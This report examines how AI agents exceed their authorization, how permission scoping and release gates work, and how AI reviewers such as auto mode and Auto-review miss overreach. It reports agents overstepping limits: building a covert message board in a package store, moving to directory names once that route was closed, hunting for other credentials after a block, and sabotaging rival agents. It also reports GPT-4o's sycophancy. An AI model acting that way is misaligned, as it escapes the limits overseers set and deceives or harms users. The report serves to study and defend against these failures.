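Zhang and colleagues conclude that a user who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to exceed its authorization in one of them. Their benchmark doesn't support that rate for ordinary work, which probably offers fewer temptations, because every task was either a case in which an agent had already overstepped or a variant of one. On the other hand, the benchmark counts only the forbidden actions listed in each contract, so it misses any others.

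Even with a contract, judgments can differ about where authority ends. One principal asked an agent to send a booker the performance dates from some show records, and the agent also sent the venue, city and ticket tier. A human annotator marked the extra details as unauthorized, but the AI model judging the runs did not. The two agreed on 97 of the 100 runs they both judged.

### Does asking first help?

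Agents consulted the principal before finishing in 31.8% of runs. They exceeded their authority in 14.0% of those runs and in 21.6% of the rest. After adjustment for model, harness, reasoning effort and domain, the odds of agents exceeding their authority were still about 40% lower when they had consulted the principal (odds ratio 0.60, 95% confidence interval 0.48 to 0.75).

This is only an association, because the agents chose when to ask. They may have asked mainly on tasks where the limit was easy to notice, and they might have respected such a limit anyway. The adjustment accounts for broad domains such as finance or travel, but not for differences between individual tasks. To find out whether asking helps, researchers would have to randomly assign which runs include a consultation.

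The principal in the experiment was also a language model following a script. It was always available, never tired of questions, and was instructed to refuse every forbidden action an agent proposed. Real users of Claude Code approve more than 90% of permission prompts, so they might well approve some of those actions. Zhang and colleagues say that studies with real principals are needed before anyone treats consultation as a cause. Even if consultation explained the whole difference, agents that always asked would presumably still overstep in about one run in seven.

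### Authorization drift

AuthorizationBench lists forbidden actions case by case. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng et al., 2026) instead divides each task's boundary into four parts: data, tools, task scope and time. The table applies this scheme to the invoice agent.

| Part of the boundary | How the invoice agent might cross it | What a credential can limit |
|---|---|---|
| Data | It reads customers' payment histories, which the fix doesn't require. | Which records it can read |
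| Tools | It emails customers to announce the fix. | Which tools it can use |
| Task scope | It also rewrites the tax calculation in the same file. | Very little, since both edits need the same permission |
| Time | It keeps changing the code after submitting the fix. | When access ends, if someone can guess how long the task will take |

In the paper's usage, drift happens without an attacker. In its main example, a user asks an agent to draft a follow-up email. The agent already has a contact record with enough information for the task, but it also queries private customer records and searches a manager's mailbox to improve the draft.

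The team built 648 tasks, each meant to have a sufficient permitted route and a tempting unauthorized shortcut, and recorded 25,207 runs with 13 models. The most capable models exceeded their authorization in 43% to 61% of runs, most often by collecting data they didn't need. Agents usually collected unneeded data in the first half of a run, and tended to go beyond the task's scope or continue past its intended end in the second half. On 86.18% of the tasks analyzed, at least one run succeeded without exceeding its authorization, so the agents could usually have avoided doing so.

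These rates are much higher than AuthorizationBench's, probably in large part because of how the team selected its tasks. The team tried each task eight times with two models and generally kept it only if at least two attempts crossed the boundary. Cao and colleagues therefore call the benchmark a stress test, not an estimate of how common drift is in ordinary use. One of the two trial models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, had the highest drift rate of the 13 models in the main experiment, which may partly reflect the selection. A person audited 20 of the finished tasks and found the permitted route feasible in only 14, so some of the overreach may have been harder to avoid than the team intended.

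The paper also finds that more capable models drift more, while AuthorizationBench found no relation between completing tasks and overstepping. An agent probably needs some competence to overstep at all, and beyond that point more competence may make little difference, which would reconcile the two results. Some of the weaker models in the drift study stayed within bounds largely because they got little done. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, drifted in 3% of runs but succeeded in only 27%. In AuthorizationBench, by contrast, three of the four models completed about 95% of tasks.

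### Package credentials at OpenAI

In May 2026, agents at OpenAI used valid credentials for a purpose that nobody at the company had planned, according to OpenAI's technical report on a later intrusion into the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI was training the agents in isolated environments, many without direct internet access. It gave them shared credentials for Artifactory, an internal service that stores software packages, so that they could still install software.

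On May 12, one agent had a task that depended on a protein database file it couldn't reach. It reasoned that an agent in another environment might have the file, so it saved a note in Artifactory, the package store, asking for an upload. Starting the next day, other agents found notes like this and added their own, and the store became a message board. According to OpenAI, the agents built and used it with the shared credentials "without exploiting a vulnerability". Agents circumvented controls later, when they exploited software flaws to reach the internet and break into outside systems.

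The message board was a false pass. The credentials let agents write files as well as fetch packages, and the service accepted the notes because its rule didn't depend on what a file was for.

Download-only credentials would probably have prevented those notes. In early July, OpenAI removed the shared credential from new research workloads and restricted the kinds of requests agents could make. Within days, agents were communicating by putting messages in directory names instead. Agents can send messages through almost any permitted action that leaves a trace other agents can see, so it is hard to remove every such channel while they share a service.

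### What least privilege prevents

Least privilege, another of the design principles in Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial, means giving a program only the permissions its job requires. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* applies the principle to agents by tying permissions to the current task and requiring explicit authorization for anything further.

Agents are commonly able to do far more than their tasks require. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes a coding assistant that connects to GitHub with an older type of access token. The assistant needs two read-only tools to summarize the open issues in one repository. The token gives it roughly 40, including 16 that can make changes, and works in every repository the token's owner can reach.

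Narrower permissions would have helped in some of this section's cases and not in others.

| Case | Effect of permissions limited to the task |
|---|---|
| Compiler overwrites billing records | Prevented, if the compiler could use only the user's rights for the user's file |
| Agent posts code on a forum | Prevented, because reading a forum doesn't require permission to post |
| Agents leave notes in a package store | Notes saved as files prevented, but perhaps not messages in directory names |
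| Agent deletes branches on a shared server | Prevented only if the user wanted nothing on the server deleted |
| Invoice agent rewrites the tax calculation | Not prevented, because the fix needs write access to the same file |

The Kiro outage at Amazon belongs with the first two, since a narrower role would have blocked the deletion.

*Compromise Is Not Consequence* (Hagverdiyev, 2026) tested whether limiting an agent's credentials prevents harmful actions. Five small language models read planted malicious instructions and then chose an action. The experiment replayed each choice under a broad credential and under credentials limited to the task. Harmful actions went through in 8.9% to 37.8% of decisions with the broad credential, depending on the model, and in none with the limited ones.

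The zero follows almost automatically from the design, because the experiment counted an action as harmful only if it fell outside the limits that the narrow credentials enforced. People had also written those limits by hand for each task. The result for the broad credential is more informative. With it, 1,649 of the 2,054 forbidden requests succeeded, so very little else was blocking them.

Kanchi tested what problems remain after a system enforces assignments. Two agents each had one security incident to resolve before a deadline, and they competed for a single escalation slot. Each had permission to change either incident but was assigned only its own. Without a defense, Claude Sonnet 4.5 interfered with the other agent's incident in 27 of 40 runs and DeepSeek V3.2 in 24. The other agent missed a deadline it could have met in 15 of the Claude runs and 14 of the DeepSeek runs. A fixed rule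 that enforced the assignments prevented all the interference and these missed deadlines.

An agent could still exaggerate the severity of its own incident to take the slot, and a few did. In one run, where an AI model enforced the assignments instead of the fixed rule, the exaggeration made the other agent miss its deadline. Setting the severity was part of the agent's job, so limiting which incidents it could change would not have prevented this. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that least privilege must also cover the arguments of each call, such as a recipient or an amount. Applying that here would require an independent record of the incident's actual severity.

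In a related experiment, the way the system presented the agents' options mattered as much as their permissions. Three models competed to finish software releases, and each could sabotage the other agent's release. None did so when the system left sabotage off the list of suggested options, even though the tool was still available. When the system listed it and stated what the agent would gain, Claude Sonnet 4.5 sabotaged the other release in all 52 runs. Two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, never interfered in 100 runs of similar tests. But they mostly cited harm or unfairness and mentioned the limits of their assignment much less often, so they might be less careful when overstepping appears harmless.

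### Credentials that expire

A credential that expires limits how long an agent, or anyone who steals the credential, can use it. This is the main protection against an agent that keeps working after its task is over. It does not prevent misuse before the credential expires, and a single write can be enough to cause damage, as when the compiler at Tymshare destroyed the billing records. A credential that expires too soon also interrupts legitimate work.

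Parkinson and colleagues propose a more flexible version, which they have not yet tested. An agent starts with a small set of permissions and can borrow more for a limited time, within limits set by its owner. Borrowing draws on a budget, and the price rises as the agent gets closer to holding a dangerous combination. One such combination is exposure to untrusted content, access to sensitive data, and a way to send data out or change things. If φ is the share of the combination that the agent would hold, the price is multiplied by

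1 / (1 − φ).

The multiplier is 1.5 if one of the three applies and 3 if two apply, and the system refuses the action if all three apply. The agent can see these multipliers while it plans, so it could choose a route to the same result with a lower one. Whether agents would use this information sensibly is an open question.

### What it costs in blocked work

*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) measured the benefits and drawbacks of limiting an AI agent's permissions to those its task needs. The tasks came from a fictional company with six departments and 15 possible permissions, weighted by risk. Limits based on an employee's department cut risk-weighted permissions by 27.9% compared with giving every agent all 15. Adding a small AI model that read each task description and predicted which permissions the task needed raised the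 reduction to 84.4%.

But 23 of the 100 test tasks lost at least one permission they needed, and the 84.4% figure includes those mistaken removals as gains. Before the experiment, Noyan had decided that real use would require keeping the share of such tasks under 10% and meeting a minimum precision, and no setting did both. Someone who can influence the task description could also trick the model into granting too much.

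Fixed prohibitions did worse when they were used without the model. One rule removed the right to make web requests from any agent that could also read uploaded files. When applied to whole departments, rules like this blocked 6% of legitimate tasks in engineering, 22% in security and 31% in data and analytics. Of the 57 blocked tasks, 56 didn't need both permissions in the forbidden pair, and the agents held both only because their department did.

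How much restricting permissions disrupts legitimate work depends on how precisely a system can match permissions to tasks. *SkillScope* (2026), which studied add-on skills for agents, found that deleting excess privileges outright substantially damaged legitimate work. When it kept those privileges available for tasks that authorized and required them, agents still completed all 249 tasks in the test. Existing permissions don't always allow such precision. In Noyan's study, a single permission to read the database covered both harmless and highly sensitive records, so no model could grant access to one without the other.

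A blocked agent may also look for another way to get access. In another example from Anthropic's log, an agent hit an authentication error and began searching configuration files for other credentials instead of asking for permission. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) found that agents commonly choose a more powerful tool when a weaker one would do, and that temporary failures make this more common. Narrowing one credential therefore achieves little if the agent can reach a broader one.

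If the agent does ask, someone has to answer, and narrow permissions generate more of the requests that people tend to approve without reading. A team can reduce the number of requests by being strict mainly about actions it can't undo. Wrongly allowing an agent to delete a database could destroy the data, while a needless block might only delay the work by a few minutes. Noyan's system similarly requires its model to be more confident when granting a high-risk permission than a low-risk one.

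## Conditions for releasing a new model

A permission check allows or blocks one action at a time, but a company that releases a new AI model makes a single decision about everything people will do with it. Nobody can list those uses beforehand, so the company has to test the model on a sample of situations and judge from the results whether it is fit to release.

A release gate has three parts. The trigger determines which models have to go through the gate, the condition is what the evidence about them must show, and the decision is someone's yes or no after seeing that evidence. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains all three but covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

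| Part | In OpenAI's framework |
|---|---|
| Trigger | A new or updated deployment has a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold that existing safeguards don't address. This includes every frontier model OpenAI plans to release and some agents it uses only internally. |
| Condition | At the "High" threshold, safeguards must sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm before deployment. At "Critical", they must do so during development too. |
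| Decision | The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, makes a recommendation. Senior leadership decides, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. |

A capability threshold describes what a model can do. For example, a model can reach the High threshold in cybersecurity by automating an entire attack on a reasonably well-defended target. OpenAI can't measure that directly, so it sets evaluation thresholds on automated tests, and a model that reaches them may have the capability. Comparing test scores with these thresholds is a mechanical control. The Safety Advisory Group then judges the quality of the evidence and can ask for more, such as red teaming, in which experts try to make the model do harm.

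Few chatbot updates carry a risk of mass death. OpenAI has a broader review for ordinary faults in a model's behaviour, and a bad update passed that review in April 2025.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company reviewed updates to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. Offline evaluations tested each new version on fixed sets of problems in areas such as maths, coding and chat. Safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly covered harm by malicious users. Experienced staff also talked to the model in what the company informally called "vibe checks". Finally, an A/B test gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those of users on the old version.

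OpenAI's April update did well on offline evaluations, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI considered whether to hold the update back for that reason despite the good results, and decided to launch it.

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model had become noticeably more sycophantic, or too eager to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The company changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

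OpenAI had already written down the relevant intent. Its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, discourages sycophancy, and staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time. But no evaluation in the launch process measured sycophancy, and research on related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the model, was not yet part of that process. The hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy either, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style.

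The A/B test did pick up the effects of sycophancy, but it probably counted them as an improvement. A user may press "thumbs up" after getting a good answer or after the model praises their bad plan, and the two ratings look identical in the data.

The update also added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, each of which looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Training therefore pushed the model towards answers that users approve of. The A/B test also measured user approval, so it was unlikely to reveal that training had pushed the model too far in that direction.

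The A/B test gave a false pass because OpenAI treated users' approval as evidence that the update was good for them. But no rule required the company to launch. People there knew about the testers' doubts and decided to launch anyway, giving more weight to the numbers. Willison (2025) considered this the biggest mistake.

OpenAI began adding sycophancy evaluations to its launch process. It also committed to blocking launches over behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even if the only evidence is qualitative and the A/B tests look good. It planned an early trial for users who want to give feedback, and promised to announce even small updates and their known limitations. It had expected the April update to be too subtle to need an announcement.

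A sycophancy evaluation will help with the next sycophantic model, but not with a fault that nobody has thought of. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks that failed in new ways the company's evaluations had missed. The evaluations had a gap this time too, but the company found it during limited internal use, before the public had the model. It paused access and used the failures to build new evaluations.

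### How much weight to give testers' unease

The case is well known because OpenAI's testers were right, so it alone doesn't show that OpenAI should have let them block the launch. OpenAI doesn't report how often testers felt that something was off about an update that turned out to be fine, and without that number it is hard to tell how well their unease predicts a real problem.

Testers who know the old model well may dislike any change in its manner. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which it had trained to flatter less. Many users complained that the new model felt cold, and OpenAI soon brought GPT-4o back for paying customers. If testers react the same way, a rule that lets their unease block a launch could prevent the release of a less sycophantic model.

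The effect of such a rule also depends on how many testers have to object. Suppose ten people test each update, and each has a 10% chance of feeling uneasy about a good update and a 40% chance of feeling uneasy about a bad one. If their reactions are independent, the results are:

| Rule | Good updates blocked | Bad updates blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Any one tester can block | 65% | 99% |
| Three testers must object | 7% | 83% |

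If 10 of 100 updates are bad, the first rule blocks nearly all of them, along with about 59 good ones. The second blocks about 8 bad updates and 6 good ones, which looks much better. But these figures assume that testers react independently, and real testers talk to each other. A serious fault may also be visible only to the one tester who happened to ask the model about a quarrel with her sister, and under the second rule her objection alone wouldn't block the update.

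A company can tolerate many false alarms if unease only delays a launch until somebody works out what the testers noticed. In April 2025, OpenAI could have asked the uneasy testers for the conversations that bothered them, looked for a pattern, and measured how often it appeared in a larger sample. That might have taken a few days, and it could have given the company a test for sycophancy before the launch instead of after it.

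OpenAI's new commitment gives no individual tester a veto. This is probably sensible given the numbers above, but it leaves the same kind of decision to people who will again have encouraging figures and want to launch.

### Google's "experimental" release

Even a good condition has no effect on a model the company considers exempt. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, labeled "experimental", on March 25, 2025, and within days anyone could use it for free. Google did not publish a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model's testing and limitations. It had promised more openness, including in safety commitments it and other AI companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul.

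Tulsee Doshi, who led product development for Gemini, told TechCrunch that Google had not published a model card because the release was experimental. She said such releases were meant to put a model out in a limited way, gather feedback and improve it before the full launch. She also said Google had already done safety testing and red teaming. The company published a card in mid-April, about three weeks after the release and two months before it declared the model generally available.

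In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was keeping them and that its models undergo rigorous safety checks, including by the UK's AI Security Institute. But Google told Time magazine that it had shared this model with the institute only after its release.

Google was late to publish the record that would have let outsiders judge its tests, but nothing in this dispute shows that it skipped them. Doshi's argument would be stronger for a trial with a few hundred invited users, because a model card may quickly go out of date while a model is still changing. Here the label made little difference to who could use the model, and Google chose the label itself. A publication requirement based on how many people outside the company can use a model would be harder to avoid.

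### Whether GPT-5.3-Codex needed more safeguards

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first that the company treated as having High capability in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains that this was a precaution, because the company had no definitive evidence of High capability but could no longer rule it out. The model had passed the thresholds on all three of OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations. In one, it completed 80% of the simulated network attacks, up from 53% for its predecessor.

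Before "large-scale internal deployment" of such a model, the framework requires safeguards against misalignment, the risk that a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had gone ahead without these safeguards. The accusation had legal weight because the California law SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them.

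OpenAI answered that these safeguards apply only if High cybersecurity capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. It believed the model lacked this ability and called the framework's wording "ambiguous". Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, quotes Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, who read the same documents and found no ambiguity. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier, weaker model had already topped benchmarks for autonomous work. It added that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release.

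The framework gives each side some support. It contains the phrase "in conjunction with", but in the table column that describes the risk. The next column lists the required safeguards and has no such qualification. But that column's heading is "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines", so OpenAI can argue that a safeguard applies only where its risk does. A second table calls for a misalignment report on any model with High capability in a tracked category, but in the row about long-range autonomy, so it doesn't settle the matter either.

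Under the stricter reading, OpenAI could still have argued that the model lacked autonomous capability, since the framework lists this among the claims a safeguards report can make. But OpenAI would have had to support the claim in a report, and the Safety Advisory Group would have had to judge whether the safeguards were sufficient. The evidence was weak. OpenAI admits that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes and the judgment of internal experts, including the advisory group. It also concedes that its monitoring of internal use, which was not in real time, would have been inadequate for such a report.

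OpenAI also applied the burden of proof differently to the two capabilities. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it couldn't rule that out, but it treated long-range autonomy as absent, citing a lack of evidence. Yet the system card says the model's performance in simulated attacks suggests "improved long-horizon autonomy". However, the model solved none of the challenges in an outside company's test of multi-stage attacks, and OpenAI may well have been right about it. But a trigger offers little protection if the company decides what it means only when it has a model ready to release.

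California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document on how its practices fit California's law and European rules. It kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of those practices.

A similar argument arose in July 2026, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Calvin told Fortune (2026) that one of the company's internal models appeared to have met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. At that level, the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

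OpenAI did apply the Critical threshold to another model soon afterwards. On August 7, it determined that its upcoming model Astra might have reached the threshold, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). By mid-August, it had paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold, while smaller runs continued. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical designation on September 1 and described stronger safeguards for the release. These delays were expensive, so the framework clearly constrains OpenAI somewhat. But OpenAI itself decides both when a model has reached the threshold and when the safeguards are good enough for work to resume.

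### Two releases without approval

OpenAI and Google each argued that a requirement didn't apply. In two other cases, a change reached users without the approval the company's own process required.

In late 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in Bing in India without review by the joint Microsoft-OpenAI safety board that was supposed to approve such deployments. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described the episode to The New York Times in 2024. Microsoft at first denied that the tests had used any OpenAI model, but later confirmed that Bing had mixed in results from an early version of GPT-4 and that the board gave its approval only afterwards.

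In the second case, xAI's chatbot Grok began on May 14, 2025, to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa when users of the social network X asked it about other things. xAI said that someone, whom it did not name, had bypassed its review process and made an unauthorized change to Grok's prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every question. The company promised to publish Grok's prompts, add checks to stop employees from changing them without review, and have staff monitor the chatbot's answers around the clock. In February, an xAI executive had blamed an employee for an earlier unapproved change, which told Grok to ignore sources accusing Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation.

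Both were cases of circumvention. The joint safety board could review the model only if Microsoft submitted it, and evidently nothing in Microsoft's systems stopped the test when Microsoft didn't. If someone at Microsoft thought a small trial didn't count as a deployment, the case was also partly a dispute about what triggers review. xAI's review process covered this kind of change, but somebody had enough access to alter the live prompt without review.

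Mechanical controls suit this problem well because a system that serves a model to users can block any model or prompt that has no approval on file. Such a block would probably have prevented both incidents, although it could not have ensured that approvers examined the change. The control has to cover prompts as well as models, because a few lines of instructions changed what Grok told its users, and OpenAI reduced GPT-4o's sycophancy the same way within hours.

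### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In most of these cases, the company that wanted to release a model also judged whether it could be released. Some companies now ask outsiders to check their reasoning. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to cause catastrophic harm through misalignment. One of its eight main claims is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which they would need to do serious harm unnoticed. Another is that the models are very unlikely to have severe hidden misalignment that affects their behaviour generally. The report also claims that Anthropic's safeguards would probably limit the harm if the company were wrong about the models.

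*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the argument on behalf of METR. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low, but they believed this mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of the safeguards or the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

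The reviewers' reasons affect how long their conclusion will hold. If the models are safe mainly because they can't do much harm unnoticed, each more capable model weakens the case. Anthropic will then have to rely on its evidence about alignment and monitoring, and METR found that evidence inadequate. A release gate that recorded only whether an outside reviewer agreed would show a "yes" and omit the reviewer's reasons.

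The review was also limited. Jurkovic and colleagues call it "relatively lightweight", and they based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication, but made no redactions.

METR had much more access for two assessments it published in November. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from AI-driven research had been low in July, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. The companion piece, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative for its conclusions about risk. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers. That is a reasonable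 concern, but the redactions mean that readers have to take much of METR's reasoning on trust.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR doesn't deserve this trust. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges adds that METR has too few people for the job and that Anthropic could withdraw any authority it has. The point about authority is hard to dispute, since METR can't stop a release. But the October review is some evidence of METR's independence, because METR was openly critical even though Anthropic could have vetoed the review.

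### The White House accord

Outside review is about to become more common. On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a safety accord with the Trump administration. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that a government task force on AI adopted its charter in October. On December 3, the task force and the companies agreed on deadlines.

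By December 31, each company must form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an external auditor to do the same (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027 (The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). The companies have also set a January date for board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The accord is nonbinding (Political Wire, 2026, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*) and has no penalties for missing a date (Faisal, 2026).

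A company can meet the December deadline by naming a team and signing a contract. The deadline does not require an auditor who can question staff, rerun evaluations and publish the results without the company's permission, so one who only reads the company's own report would also satisfy it.

Paperwork still has some value. An auditor who compared Microsoft's tests with the safety board's approvals would have found the missing approval, and regular checks make it riskier to skip one. The standards due in January could do more if they define what each control has to achieve and have auditors test whether it does. Standards that require only that a company have a review process and follow it would not have stopped the GPT-4o update, because OpenAI ran the offline evaluations, the expert testing and the A/B test before the people responsible decided to release it.

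## Using an AI model to judge whether an action fits the intent

Company leaders have time to debate whether to release a model, but no committee could review the thousands of actions an agent can take in a day. Anthropic and OpenAI have therefore given much of this review to AI models. The idea is that a second model can compare an action with what the user asked for, which a fixed rule can't do.

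Someone at Anthropic asked an agent to set up read-only access to billing data, and the agent tried to grant a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. Anthropic reports that its AI reviewer blocked the action because the role exceeded the request. A permission check would have allowed the action if the agent's credentials included the right to grant roles.

Part of the gain comes from also giving the reviewer the user's own words, since nobody could write a fixed rule for everything a user might type. Those words can still be ambiguous, as the request "clean up old branches" was.

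### How auto mode decides

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) announced the feature in March as a research preview. New interactive sessions now start in it on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). When the agent proposes an action, the software goes through these steps:

1. Claude Code applies the user's fixed rules, which can allow a command, forbid it or demand a prompt. While auto mode is on, it suspends rules broad enough to permit almost anything, such as one that allows every Python command.
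2. It generally lets the agent read files, and edit files in the project's folder, without review. Edits to a few protected files, including Claude Code's own settings, do need review.
3. It sends nearly everything else to the classifier, mainly shell commands, web requests and calls to outside services.
4. The classifier gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it would block, it considers the same material again and reasons step by step before it decides.

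The classifier receives the user's messages, the agent's actions (apart from simple lookups) and the project's standing instructions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations, so they can't influence the classifier's decision. It also removes the results of the agent's actions, so instructions planted in a web page can't reach the classifier directly.

When Anthropic tried including that material, the classifier got worse at catching overreach. When Anthropic removed both that material and the user's messages, the classifier missed the least overreach but blocked actions that users had plainly asked for. With the chosen design, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up an ID or invented it if, for example, the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that ID.

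The classifier's policy is a set of plain-language rules against actions such as mass deletion, production deployments and weakening security. A few rules, chiefly the ban on sending private data outside, apply whatever the user says. A specific request from the user can lift most of the others. In Anthropic's example, "clean up the repo" doesn't authorize a force-push, which overwrites a branch's history on the server, but "force-push this branch" does.

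After a refusal, the agent usually learns which rule it broke. It is instructed to look for a safer route and not to work around the block. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If no user is present, it originally ended the run at that point, but it now refuses the action and lets the agent continue. If the classifier returns no verdict, the action doesn't run.

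### How Auto-review decides

OpenAI's Codex works inside its sandbox without review, and the reviewer checks only its requests to go outside. OpenAI's *Auto-review* lists the main kinds: commands that need wider permissions, blocked network connections, edits outside the permitted folders, visits to new websites, and certain calls to outside tools. In OpenAI's snapshot of 10,000 actions, 720 went to the reviewer, which denied 7.

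The reviewer is a Codex agent with a narrower job. It receives a condensed transcript with the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and its relevant actions and their results, but not its hidden reasoning. It can also look things up, though it rarely does. It could therefore check whether job abc123 appeared in a real list. But it also reads outside text and the agent's own account of its work. Anthropic removes both from its classifier's input because they might mislead it.

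The reviewer weighs the user's intent, the environment, the security policy and the likely damage. Trębacz and colleagues explain that the reviewer approves some nominally risky actions when the user has explicitly requested them. When it denies a request, it gives the agent its reasons. The agent must not then pursue the same outcome by another route. It has to find a materially safer alternative or ask the user.

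OpenAI interrupts the agent after three denials in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews within the same turn. A user can approve one retry of the exact action that was denied, but the reviewer checks the retry too and may deny it again if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial.

### How often the reviewers are wrong

Anthropic tested its classifier on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, and the classifier blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. To measure misses, the company collected 52 real "overeager" actions, in which an agent was trying to help but went beyond what the user would have approved. The classifier let 9 of the 52 (17%) through.

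That is a small sample. With p = 9/52, n = 52 and z = 1.96, Wilson's formula for a 95% confidence interval is

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n),

and it gives a range from 9.4% to 29.7%. The true miss rate could plausibly be one in eleven or three in ten. The interval also covers only chance. Anthropic found the 52 actions because an employee refused them or someone flagged them afterwards, so overreach that nobody noticed isn't in the sample, and it may be harder to catch.

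Anthropic could have missed fewer overeager actions by using only the quick first check, which missed 6.6% of them but blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. If 10 in 10,000 actions were overeager, the quick check would miss fewer than one of them and block about 850 harmless actions. Both stages together would miss nearly two and block about 40 harmless actions. An agent that met 850 needless refusals would get much less done, and users would probably switch the reviewer off.

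If the classifier wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, independently, about 10% of sessions with just 26 harmless actions will include a refusal. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at the payroll company Gusto include a refusal, and takes this as evidence that the classifier is useful. But false positives alone could produce that rate, so the figure doesn't show how many of Gusto's refusals were justified.

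OpenAI tested mostly on synthetic cases, because its own traffic contains too few dangerous ones. Auto-review denied 90.3% of the overeager actions and 99.3% of the actions that followed planted instructions. Trębacz and colleagues don't report the number of cases. In a sample of real requests that users had approved, Auto-review approved 99.1%. OpenAI treats this as a measure of usability, but people approve many requests carelessly, so some of the other 0.9% may have been correct denials.

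Auto-review missed 9.7% of overeager actions and Anthropic's auto mode missed 17%, but the difference doesn't show that Auto-review is the better reviewer. The 9.7% falls inside the interval for the 17%, and Auto-review was tested on invented cases, which may be easier to catch. Auto mode missed only 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data.

### A stress test with an 81% miss rate

Auto mode did far worse in its first independent evaluation, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026). The evaluation used 128 requests about four routine chores: deleting old branches, cancelling jobs on a computing cluster, restarting services and deleting stored files. The requests varied in vagueness, number of targets and stakes. For each request, a fixed list specified which targets the user had authorized, and the simulated environment also contained similar targets that the agent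 had to leave alone.

An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted 253 actions that would change something. Of these, 142 affected unauthorized targets, and auto mode allowed 115 of them.

| Route | Unauthorized actions | Allowed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits to project files, which skip the classifier | 51 | 51 | 100% |
| Actions the classifier reviewed | 91 | 64 | 70.3% |
| All | 142 | 115 | 81.0% |

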